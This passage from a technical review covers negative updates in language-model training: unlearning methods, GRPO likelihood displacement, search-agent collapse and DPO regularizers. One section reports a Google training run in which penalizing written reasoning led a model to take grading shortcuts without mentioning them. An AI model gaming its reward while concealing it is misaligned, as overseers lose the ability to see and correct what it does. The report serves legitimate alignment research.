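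NPO was stable, but it hardly reduced the overlap between the models' continuations and the original books. One possible reason is that Dou and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.4, which makes the weight fade four times as fast as it would at 0.1. The weight drops to about 0.04 after the log-probability falls by only 10.

Their own method, Stable Sequential Unlearning, avoids gradient ascent. It trains a copy of the model on the book, changing only the most relevant parameters, and then subtracts those changes from the model. After ten rounds on Llama, MMLU accuracy was 0.60 and the MT-Bench score was 8.0. But in every unlearning method they tested, some knowledge of earlier books returned as the model unlearned later ones.

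### Penalizing fewer tokens and adding good ones

Much of a forget text is harmless. If an answer about an invented author is "She was born in Lisbon", the model only needs to forget "Lisbon", but gradient ascent and NPO also penalize "She was born in". Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to mark the unwanted words in the 5% TOFU task. As an alternative for long texts, they hid each word in turn from a small language model and treated the words it could predict as harmless.

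Ordinary NPO reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11, and applying NPO only to the marked words still reduced it by 74%. The loss on the unmarked words rose during training, although nothing penalized them directly. Zhou and colleagues therefore added ordinary training on those words, which slowed the decline in utility.

They also changed the penalty to apply to the unwanted token's logit alone. NPO lowers a token's probability partly by raising the logits of competing tokens, which causes the squeezing effect. The new penalty largely avoided squeezing in the earlier four-token example. The combined method, Targeted Preference Optimization, unlearned roughly as well as NPO on the 5% task and preserved much more utility. On MUSE, however, its utility was zero on both tasks without a retain loss.

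Pang and colleagues instead combined each forget example with several harmless ones. In the TOFU experiments, these were the most similar examples from the retain set, or a safe reply such as "I don't know" if nothing similar existed. A setting called the smoothing rate divides the training signal between the forget example and the harmless ones. At zero the method is plain gradient ascent, and at negative values it trains the model more strongly away from the forget example while also training it towards the harmless ones.

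The benefits of smoothing depended on the model. On the 1% TOFU task, the best smoothing rates raised forget quality from 0.054 to 0.405 in OPT-2.7B and from 0.054 to 0.097 in Phi-1.5B. In Llama-2-7B, no rate improved on gradient ascent's 0.007, though utility rose slightly. The best rate also differed between models, and Pang and colleagues found it by trying many values.

### Admitting that the knowledge is gone

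A model that has forgotten something should ideally tell the user that it doesn't know. Gu and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods for this behavior by adding a fifth option, "I don't know", to multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology from WMDP, a benchmark for dangerous knowledge. Models trained with gradient ascent, NPO and related methods chose that option very often, which made them appear honest.

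Then the researchers replaced the text of the fifth option with "I like the weather in California", and the models kept choosing it. When they moved the "I don't know" option to random positions, the NPO model chose it 19% of the time, about as often as random guessing. These models had learned to avoid the first four letters and had also lost much of their general knowledge and ability to follow instructions.

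Training a model to answer "I don't know" had a different weakness. The model often refused to answer but still picked the right option in multiple-choice questions, so the training had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

Gu and colleagues got the best overall results from RMU. *TULIP* (2026) explains that RMU pushes the model's internal representations of forget texts towards a random direction. It doesn't directly lower the probability of any text. RMU removed the hazardous knowledge and preserved other abilities, but the model refused only 1.4% of written questions about the forgotten material and often invented answers. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, it made up a description of the drug.

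The paper's own method, ReVa, starts from an RMU model and moves its representations of the texts it is meant to forget towards the state the model is in when it refuses. The refusal rate rose to 60.9%, and for 45.4% of questions the model also refused a follow-up. Fine-tuning the RMU model to say "I don't know" gave a similar refusal rate, 63.4%, but the model refused both times for only 26.2% of questions.

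### Which methods lead

No single method leads on every test. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which brought nine methods and three benchmarks into one framework, found that SimNPO and RMU performed strongly but that the rankings changed easily. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) reports that its new method, ROSU, had the best overall score on TOFU, ahead of NPO, SimNPO and RMU. On WMDP, ROSU had the best combined score for removing hazardous knowledge and preserving MMLU accuracy. The TOFU experiment used a model with only one billion parameters. The paper's example answers to forget questions were fluent but contained wrong names.

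Results for older methods depend heavily on tuning. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) names RMU as the clearest case, because choosing the wrong layer can greatly change its score. A new method can therefore look better than it is if its developers tuned it more carefully than the methods they compared it with. NPO remains a common baseline, and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (November 2026) still ran it with $\beta = 0.1$.

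RMU has the strongest support from independent researchers for removing hazardous knowledge, although *Unlearning That Lasts* found that it made answers noticeably worse. ROSU has the best recent TOFU result for removing facts about particular people, but so far only its developers have made that comparison. Shankar and colleagues conclude that none of the method families they reviewed produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

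## Negative updates in reinforcement learning

Unlearning and DPO usually use a fixed set of bad texts. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers, so its mistakes change as it learns. These mistakes are on-policy, which reduces the squeezing effect, but they often closely resemble the model's good answers. Most research on the resulting side effects concerns group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which developers often use with problems whose answers a program can check.

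### How GRPO weights an answer

GRPO weights each answer by comparing its score with those of other answers to the same question. If answer $i$ has the score $r_i$, and the group's scores have the average $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer gets the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A positive weight raises the probability of the answer, and a negative one lowers it. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to help give each token its own weight. GRPO avoids training that network by giving every token in an answer the same weight, so the sound steps in a wrong answer get the same weight as the mistakes.

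If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the weights depend only on the share $p$ of correct answers. Each correct answer gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Weight of each correct answer | Weight of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

GRPO therefore penalizes a mistake most heavily on questions that the model usually gets right, where the wrong answer may share most of its reasoning with the correct ones. If all eight answers begin with the same words, the updates to the probabilities of those words cancel because the answers' weights sum to zero. Once the answers diverge, the same correct step appears in different contexts, and lowering its probability in the wrong answer can also lower it in the correct ones.

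GRPO also uses clipping, which stops pushing down a token in a wrong answer once the token's probability has fallen by a set fraction, such as 20%, since the model wrote that answer. But the updated model writes the next batch of answers, and the limit is then measured from its new probabilities. Clipping therefore slows the loss of probability without capping the total loss over a whole run.

### When correct answers barely gain

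Deng and colleagues measured how much one GRPO update raises the probability of the correct answers to a question. They used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, sampled eight answers to each mathematics question and kept the questions with both correct and wrong answers. They then repeated each update with the negative weights on wrong answers set to zero.

With the negative weights, the correct answers to many questions became only slightly more likely, and in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model a significant share of them became less likely. Without those weights, the gains were often several times larger. Deng and colleagues call the problem lazy likelihood displacement, which occurs when a correct answer's log-probability falls, or rises by less than a small threshold. The term is broader than likelihood displacement, which requires a fall.

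Negative updates can also help correct answers. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the correct answers to some questions gained more probability with negative updates than without them, possibly because the probability taken from a wrong answer went to a correct answer that the model already favoured.

Correct answers gained least when the wrong answers were nearly right. In one case, the answer marked wrong was correct but in the wrong format. In another, the question was how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. The wrong answer listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it left out 29 and counted eight instead of nine. GRPO penalized the correct list of primes as heavily as the mistake.

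Deng and colleagues extended the theory behind the CHES score to groups of answers. Their version keeps the coefficients that CHES sets to one and compares the harm from wrong answers with the help that correct answers give each other. They used it to rank 57 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, for the DeepSeek model. The ten highest-scoring questions included five of the ten whose correct answers gained least, compared with about two expected by chance.

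When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without any negative updates, it averaged 39.8% on five mathematics tests, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. About half of this 1.3-point drop comes from a single AIME problem, because that test has only 30 problems and counts as much as the larger ones. The result is weak evidence that negative updates help, and it doesn't support removing them.

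### Sparing the sound steps

Deng and colleagues' remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), reduces the penalty only on the tokens where it seems to do the most harm. For each token of a wrong answer, NTHR adds up the predicted effect of penalizing that token on every token of every correct answer in the group. It shrinks the token's negative weight if the total exceeds a threshold based on how strongly the correct answers affect each other. In the question about primes, the tokens with high totals included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which a correct solution also needs.

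In the one-update test, removing the penalty from these tokens increased the gains of the correct answers on every question. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly, so the score identifies tokens whose penalties particularly limit those gains.

The benefit after full training is less clear. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The last column shows the change from GRPO to NTHR on the three larger tests. It excludes AIME, which has 30 problems, and AMC, another competition, which has 40.

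| Model | Before training | GRPO | NTHR | Change, all five tests | Change, three larger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training problems | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 | +1.8 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 | +2.4 | −1.2 |

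NTHR had the higher overall average in all five comparisons. The largest improvement, for Qwen2.5-3B, came from solving five more AMC problems and one more AIME problem, though the model did worse on the three larger tests combined. NTHR reliably raises the probability of correct answers after one update, but these results don't establish that it makes the finished model better at mathematics.

### The collapse of search agents

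Lazy likelihood displacement mostly slows learning in mathematics, but it may do much more damage in models that use a search engine. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer factual questions by writing a query, reading the results and then searching again or answering. GRPO training of such agents often collapses. In this study, it collapsed within 300 steps for all four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

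The likelihood of correct answers went through three phases. Until about step 60 it hardly changed, while the model's scores rose. From about step 60 to step 120 it fell slowly, but the scores kept rising and the gradients stayed stable, so the decline was not visible in the scores. After about step 120 it dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the scores fell.

The researchers also applied single GRPO updates to copies of the model saved at different stages of training. For copies saved between steps 120 and 140, one update lowered the likelihood of correct answers for more than half of the questions tested.

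According to Deng and colleagues, search makes the problem worse partly because wrong answers increasingly begin with a good search. By step 140, the first query in about 60% of wrong answers retrieved the same documents as a query from a correct answer. GRPO still penalized these queries because the final answers were wrong. The likelihood of the first query fell faster than that of the next action, and eventually the model wrote nonsense instead of a query.

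The other reason is that search results are unlike the text the model would write itself, so the model gives lower probabilities to the tokens that follow them. This can become self-reinforcing, because less likely tokens get larger negative updates, which make them even less likely.

Interference between similar answers fits the evidence on this collapse better than squeezing, which doesn't explain it alone. Squeezing would concentrate probability on a few tokens, but the entropy of the models' predictions rose sharply before the collapse, so probability was spreading out.

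The proposed fix, LLDS, adds a penalty when an answer that GRPO didn't mean to suppress becomes less likely. It covers all answers with a weight of zero or more. Let $\Delta_k$ be the fall in the log-probability of token $k$ since the model wrote the answer. For each action, such as one search query, the penalty is

$$\sum_k \max(0,\Delta_k)\quad\text{if}\quad \sum_k\Delta_k>0,\quad\text{and otherwise } 0$$

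Suppose a query has three tokens whose log-probabilities change by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. The whole query has become less likely, so the penalty is the sum of the two decreases, 0.4. If the second token had gained 0.5, the query would have become more likely and the penalty would be zero.

In the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, training with ordinary GRPO collapsed at around step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse only to about step 220, while a weight of 0.2 kept training stable through at least step 500. Average accuracy on seven question-answering tests was 44.1% with the penalty and 33.6% with ordinary GRPO. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, the averages were 48.0% and 35.0%.

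The GRPO figures come from an earlier paper, which reported the best checkpoint before collapse, so they don't reflect any decline after it. The two sets of runs also differed in other ways, such as the maximum number of searches. The stability results are more direct because the researchers ran both methods themselves. These results suggest that falling likelihood contributes to the collapse, but a penalty that limits how far each update moves the model might stabilize training whatever the cause.

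### Do negative updates narrow exploration?

Reinforcement learning depends on exploration, because a model can only earn a reward for a new approach if it tries one. Several papers from 2026 claim that negative updates reduce exploration by concentrating probability on the approaches that were already most likely.

*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO and measured Pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. The table shows the results in percent, averaged over five competitions with 30 problems each. SPS is also the name of the remedy the paper proposes.

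| Model | Training questions | Before training | GRPO | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3,000 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 42.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 5,000 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 45.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 10,000 | 40.0 | 37.3 | 45.3 |
| 7 billion | 3,000 | 34.7 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| 7 billion | 5,000 | 34.7 | 50.7 | 48.7 |
| 7 billion | 10,000 | 34.7 | 47.3 | 51.3 |

After GRPO, the smaller model solved between four and six fewer of the 150 problems, while the larger model solved at least 19 more. Huo and colleagues suggest that the smaller model started with a more peaked distribution, which made squeezing stronger. But before training, the smaller model solved more problems in 128 attempts than the larger one did, so it didn't obviously lack alternatives. Because GRPO combines positive and negative updates, the experiment can't show which caused the losses.

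SPS alternates GRPO with brief periods of training that raise the probability of answers the model has sampled, especially unlikely ones. This resembles Ren and Sutherland's proposal to make rejected responses more likely before DPO. But Huo and colleagues used only four steps per period, with a learning rate one-thousandth of GRPO's. Such small changes seem unlikely to have caused the differences in the table.

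*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the loss of alternative solutions reinforces itself. Rewarding one correct solution makes the others less likely, so the model samples them less often, and a solution it never samples can't earn a reward. Negative updates don't restore these solutions, because most of the probability they remove goes to tokens that are already likely.

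To estimate how much a model could lose in this way, they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the beginnings of correct solutions to 1,000 problems. The model's most likely next token matched the solution's next token 83.8% of the time, and one of its eight most likely tokens matched 97.5% of the time. They infer that a model restricted to its top token would lose about 16% of valid reasoning, but that doesn't follow, because a different token may begin another correct solution. For example, if the written solution continues with "so" and the model prefers "therefore", no reasoning is lost.

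Their remedy changes the update on wrong answers. The update still lowers the probability of the sampled token, but it also raises the combined probability of the original model's eight most likely tokens, excluding the sampled one. They report that this improved Pass@1 by up to 6% over GRPO with a KL penalty and recovered 1.5% to 3.3% in Pass@k.

The same softmax rule can support a more favourable view of negative updates. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model has several likely ways to continue a solution, penalizing one moves most of the removed probability to the others, so the model becomes more likely to try one of them. For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.33 each and all other tokens share 0.01. One step of size 1 against the first token reduces its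 probability to 0.15 and raises the other two to 0.42 each.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about how often each situation occurs. Penalizing a rare token raises the probability of the most likely token, while penalizing a token with more than half of the probability makes every alternative more likely. GRPO penalizes tokens that the model itself sampled, so it penalizes likely tokens more often than training on text from other sources would.

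RRV and colleagues also show how slowly a confident model changes. If the sampled token has a probability of $1-\epsilon$, one update changes that probability by about $\eta A\epsilon^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $A$ the answer's weight. If $N$ tokens are equally likely, the change is about $\eta A\frac{1}{N}(1-\frac{1}{N})$. With $\eta$ and $A$ set to 1, this is 0.0001 for a token with a probability of 0.99 but 0.19 for one of four equally likely tokens. This supports the pessimistic argument's claim that negative updates take a long time to correct a model that has become confident in a bad continuation.

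RRV and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on different correct solutions to the same questions before GRPO, to keep several continuations likely. This raised Pass@64 by 2.3 to 6.6 points over GRPO alone on six mathematics tests. The result is consistent with their analysis, but they didn't vary the negative updates, and training on different solutions could also help through the positive updates.

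None of these experiments shows that negative updates cause the loss of exploration over a whole run. Zhu and colleagues' earlier result suggests that positive updates cause it, because Pass@k at large $k$ fell when training rewarded correct answers without penalizing wrong ones.

### Separating the two parts over whole runs

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang and colleagues examined positive and negative updates separately at many points in complete training runs. In their method, endpoint probing, the endpoints are the final model's answers to prompts it didn't train on. For each earlier checkpoint, the researchers estimate whether the next update moves the model towards or away from those answers.

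The estimate is the inner product of two gradients:

$$\delta=\langle \nabla L_{\text{end}},\,\nabla L\rangle$$

Here $L_{\text{end}}$ is the model's loss on the endpoints and $L$ is the training loss, or one part of it. A positive score means the update makes the final answers more likely. Because gradients add, the scores of the positive and negative parts sum to the score of the whole update. If the positive part scores +3 and the negative part −4, the whole update scores −1. In checks on DPO and PPO, the scores almost perfectly predicted the effect of one step on the endpoint loss.

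| Training | Positive part | Negative part | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | None | Towards | Towards |
| DPO, prompts like the training data | Towards | No clear effect | Towards |
| DPO, other prompts, early in training | Towards | Away | Towards |
| DPO, other prompts, late in training | Away | Towards | Towards |
| PPO | Towards | Away | Near zero, slightly away |
| GRPO | Towards | Away | Near zero |

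The NPO runs trained models to unlearn 5% of TOFU's invented authors. Although the loss only penalized unwanted answers, its updates kept pushing the models towards the answers they finally gave, as we would expect from the squeezing effect.

In DPO, the positive and negative parts switched roles during training on prompts unlike the training data. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and took these prompts from Anthropic-HH. Early in training, the negative part pushed the model away from its eventual answers. Later, it pushed the model towards them, while the positive part pushed it away. In Qwen3-1.7B, too, the negative part gave a sustained push towards the eventual answers only late in training.

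Wang and colleagues warn against extrapolating from one step because of these reversals. A calculation at the first step would have given the wrong sign for the negative part's later effect. The squeezing effect moves probability towards whichever answer is currently most probable, but later updates can change which answer that is. The positive updates also change the model between negative updates. The same caution applies to Deng and colleagues' one-update test, which reset the model for every question and so couldn't show whether a small loss would grow or disappear over hundreds of steps.

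In PPO and GRPO, the negative part consistently worked against the positive part. Wang and colleagues think this sustains exploration by stopping the model from settling too quickly on its final answers. They acknowledge that a push away from those answers doesn't prove that the model finds better ones.

The PPO scores are also puzzling. If every update had moved the model slightly away from its final answers, those answers should have become less likely during training, yet the finished model tends to give them. The scores may not account for the optimizer, which rescales gradients, or for other terms in the loss.

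A part with a negative score can still be useful. Removing DPO's negative part early in training, or its positive part late in training, lowered the model's win rate, even though each part was pushing the model away from the final answers at that stage. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the positive part to the negative one. For PPO and GRPO, they tested schedules that weaken or strengthen the negative part during training.

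These versions scored higher than the originals on conversation, mathematics and tool use, with three runs per setting. But the best schedules came from tuning on validation data, and they didn't all change the negative part in the same direction. The results support adjusting the strength of negative updates but don't give a general rule for how strong to make them.

### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

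Negative updates can also make a model less open about taking shortcuts, which here means exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task properly. This side effect doesn't come from the softmax or from similar answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

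*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training, so the model wasn't simply taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

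The likely cause is the reward. Suppose a successful shortcut earns 1 point, mentioning it in the reasoning subtracts 0.5, and an honest failure earns 0. An unmentioned shortcut earns the most, so training makes it more likely even if the model rarely produced one before. By contrast, the squeezing effect moves probability to an answer because the model already favours it, even if that answer earns no reward. Sparing harmless tokens from penalties, as NTHR does, wouldn't solve the Gemini problem, because unmentioned shortcuts would still score highest.

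## Regularizers that hold up the preferred answer

In reinforcement learning, the LLDS penalty stabilized search agents by discouraging updates that made good answers less likely. Developers have tried similar remedies in DPO, where preferred responses often lose probability even though the loss compares the model with a frozen reference model. These remedies usually keep the preferred response's probability up, but in two comparisons from 2026 they mostly produced worse models than ordinary DPO did.

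### Why the reference model is not enough

The derivation of DPO starts from an objective that rewards good answers and subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward. The KL penalty covers every possible answer, so moving most of the probability to an unseen answer would incur a large penalty. The best model for this objective gives each answer a probability of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward therefore equals $\beta$ times the change in the answer's log-probability from the reference model, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$.

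DPO assumes that the chance of one answer being preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The term $Z(x)$, the only one that involves other answers, is the same for both, so it cancels and leaves only the margin.

If the data compared every answer with every other, the margins would still determine all the probabilities, but most datasets have only one pair per prompt. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the third never appears in training.

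| Answer | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Dispreferred | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Third answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Both trained models make the preferred answer four times as likely as the dispreferred one, so they have the same DPO loss. The KL penalty would be 0.08 for model A and 0.97 for model B.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proves that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the training pairs. This objective favours displacement. Each answer contributes $t\log t$ to the KL penalty, weighted by its reference probability, where $t$ is its probability divided by its reference probability. This expression is 0 at $t=1$ and reaches its minimum of −0.37 at $t=0.37$, so lowering an answer's probability can reduce its contribution. The answers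 that gain probability more than offset this reduction in the full penalty, but nothing offsets it when the penalty covers only the training pair.

The paper shows that the best model for the restricted objective then gives each training answer at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some answer outside the pair has at least as high a reward. This condition is easy to meet because there are so many possible answers. The proof describes an ideal solution rather than the path that training takes, so it explains why displacement is possible under DPO but not why it happens in a particular run.

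### Adding an SFT term

The simplest remedy adds the SFT loss for the preferred response, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron among the models whose developers used this kind of regularizer.

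An ordinary DPO step moves the parameters along $g^+-g^-$, the difference between the two responses' gradients. Its size $C$ includes $\beta$ and DPO's fading weight, here called $w$. The SFT term adds another push along $g^+$. If $s=\lambda/(\beta w)$ is the size of that push relative to DPO's own, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+\mid x)\approx C\left[(1+s)\lVert g^+\rVert^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\right]$$

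$$\Delta\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\approx C\left[(1+s)\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\lVert g^-\rVert^2\right]$$

In the earlier example, the squared norms were 4 and 9 and the inner product was 5, so ordinary DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both responses. With the SFT term, the preferred response's log-probability changes by $4(1+s)-5$ in units of $C$. It stops falling when $s$ reaches 0.25. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $w$ at its starting value of 0.5, that requires a $\lambda$ of 0.0125.

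A much larger SFT term causes new problems. Above $s=0.8$, the dispreferred response also becomes more likely. Above $s=3$, the margin shrinks, because the SFT term raises the dispreferred response by 5 for every 4 it raises the preferred one. In safety training, practising a refusal could therefore make a similarly worded harmful answer more likely.

The right weight for the SFT term also changes during training. DPO's push weakens as the margin grows, but the SFT term's weight stays fixed. If the gradients in the example didn't change, a $\lambda$ of 0.0125 would be just large enough at the start but would begin to raise the dispreferred response's probability once the margin reached about 17.

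An SFT term does limit the total fall. The DPO loss starts at 0.69 and can't go below zero. If the combined loss is no higher at the end of training than at the start, the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the training data can have fallen by at most $0.69/\lambda$. That is less than 1 when $\lambda$ is 1, but 55 when $\lambda$ is 0.0125. (Some implementations average the SFT loss over the tokens of an answer, and $\lambda$ must then be larger to have the same effect.)

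Yuan and colleagues tested four losses that explicitly support the preferred response (CPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPO-Positive) on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. All four consistently raised the log-probability of preferred responses, while ordinary DPO tended to lower it for both preferred and rejected responses.

### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive, a loss from Pal and colleagues, supports the preferred response only when it is less likely than under the reference model. Let $u^+$ and $u^-$ be the changes in the two log-probabilities relative to the reference model. As Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, write it, the loss is

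$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[u^+-u^--\lambda\max(0,-u^+)\right]\right)$$

If the preferred response has gained probability, the last term is zero and the loss is the same as in DPO. If it has lost probability, the term multiplies the push on the preferred response by $1+\lambda$. In the example with squared norms of 4 and 9, a $\lambda$ of 0.25 would again be enough to stop the preferred response from losing probability.

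Razin and colleagues group DPO-Positive with losses that add an SFT term, but DPO-Positive's extra term applies only while the preferred response is less likely than it is under the reference model. An SFT term keeps training the model to imitate that response however likely it already is.

DPO-Positive doesn't guarantee that the preferred response keeps its reference probability, because a large enough fall in the dispreferred response can outweigh the penalty. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 5 and the dispreferred one's by 18, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\lambda$ at 1, the loss still improves from 0.69 to 0.37. It would get worse only if $\lambda$ were above 2.6. Even with $\lambda$ at 5, the loss is almost zero if the preferred response falls by 20 and the dispreferred one by 200. The penalty's push on the preferred response has nearly vanished by then, because it shrinks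 with the rest of the DPO update.

### Replacing the KL penalty

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO* changes the penalty from which DPO is derived, instead of adding a term to the loss. An f-divergence is a family of penalties of the form

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(t_y),\qquad t_y=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the KL penalty. For a suitable $f$, the same derivation as before leads to the loss

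$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta f'(t_{y^+})-\beta f'(t_{y^-})\right)$$

where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. Earlier work had required $f$ to be convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. The paper proves that this isn't necessary. If $f$ is smooth for positive $t$ and $f'(t)$ has a limit as $t$ approaches zero, the derivation works exactly when that limit is $-\infty$. The condition ensures that the best model never gives any answer a probability of zero. If it did, the answer's reward could not be recovered from its probability, and the rewards would not drop out of the loss.

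To resist displacement, $f$ must also have its minimum at $t=1$ or above. Otherwise, under the restricted objective, lowering the probability of the training answers can reduce the penalty. The minimum is at 0.37 for KL and 0.57 for χPO, an earlier alternative. The paper's choice, SquaredPO, uses $f(t)=\frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at 1. This function isn't convex, but it meets both conditions.

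The condition on the minimum is necessary but not known to be sufficient, and SquaredPO's gradient gives some reason to doubt that it is. The loss multiplies DPO's push on each response by $(1-u)e^{-u}$, where $u$ is the change in that response's log-probability. At the start of training, both changes are zero and both multipliers are 1, so the first step is the same as in DPO and can lower the preferred response's probability just as much. If the preferred response's log-probability has fallen by 1 and the dispreferred one's by 3, the multipliers are 5.4 and 80, so the push on the preferred response has grown, as the paper points out, but far less than the push against the dispreferred one.

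SquaredPO also stops updating the model much sooner than DPO does. With $\beta$ at 0.01, its update has practically vanished once the log-probability of the dispreferred response alone has fallen by 6, while DPO's weight has dropped only from 0.5 to 0.485. Some of the protection may therefore come from stopping early.

The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs with that value of $\beta$. GPT-4 then compared its summaries with the untrained model's. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summary.

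| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

SquaredPO prevented the decline that DPO showed in longer training, but it barely improved on the untrained model. Stopping DPO after one epoch would have worked at least as well. After one epoch, the two methods also scored almost the same on general conversation tests, although the researchers had not tuned SquaredPO's settings.

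SquaredPO had a much clearer effect on preferred responses, which still lost probability, but less than under DPO. Among the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. In a smaller Qwen2 model trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%.

### Answers outside the training pairs

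SFT terms, DPO-Positive and f-divergences all act only on answers in the dataset. Any one long answer has a tiny share of the model's probability, so holding that share steady still lets almost all the rest shift. Other answers are protected only if they are similar to the ones in the dataset. Raising the probability of the opening "I can't" in one refusal probably helps other refusals that start the same way, but may not help a refusal in different words. Retain losses in unlearning have the same limitation.

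Changing the f-divergence doesn't solve this. DPO's loss is unchanged when the penalty ignores unseen answers, and the proof covers every f-divergence that leads to a usable loss, including SquaredPO's.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, try to protect unseen answers indirectly. Their method, N-DPO, penalizes changes in the combined probability of the two training answers:

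$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)^2$$

The bars indicate an average probability per token (the geometric mean), which keeps long answers from dominating. In the example with three one-token answers, the combined probability starts at 0.70. Model A keeps it there and has no penalty, while model B reduces it to 0.05 and has a penalty of $7.0\lambda$. N-DPO therefore distinguishes two models that DPO treats as equal. The protection is weaker for longer answers, because keeping the sum of two per-token averages constant doesn't keep the total probability of all other answers constant. The penalty also doesn't control how probability is divided among those other answers.

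### Does a more probable preferred answer make a better model?

Shi and colleagues tested this with Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models. They trained the models with DPO and two related losses at several settings, then used a reward model to compare the answers with those of other chatbots. Models that gave preferred responses a higher probability did not consistently win more often, and the best models were not always those that made preferred responses most likely and dispreferred ones least likely. A higher probability for preferred responses was associated with better recall of facts, while a slightly lower one was associated with more varied answers and better performance on new prompts.

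Too large a fall in the preferred answer's probability was also harmful. Shi and colleagues identify two warning signs that developers can use to judge when the fall has gone too far: the combined probability of the model's ten most likely next tokens shrinks, or the entropy over those tokens starts to decrease after rising.

Im and colleagues compared the remedies directly. They trained three models on UltraFeedback for one epoch and measured their length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares the answers. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out UltraFeedback pairs that the model ranks correctly by its own per-token reward. All figures are percentages.

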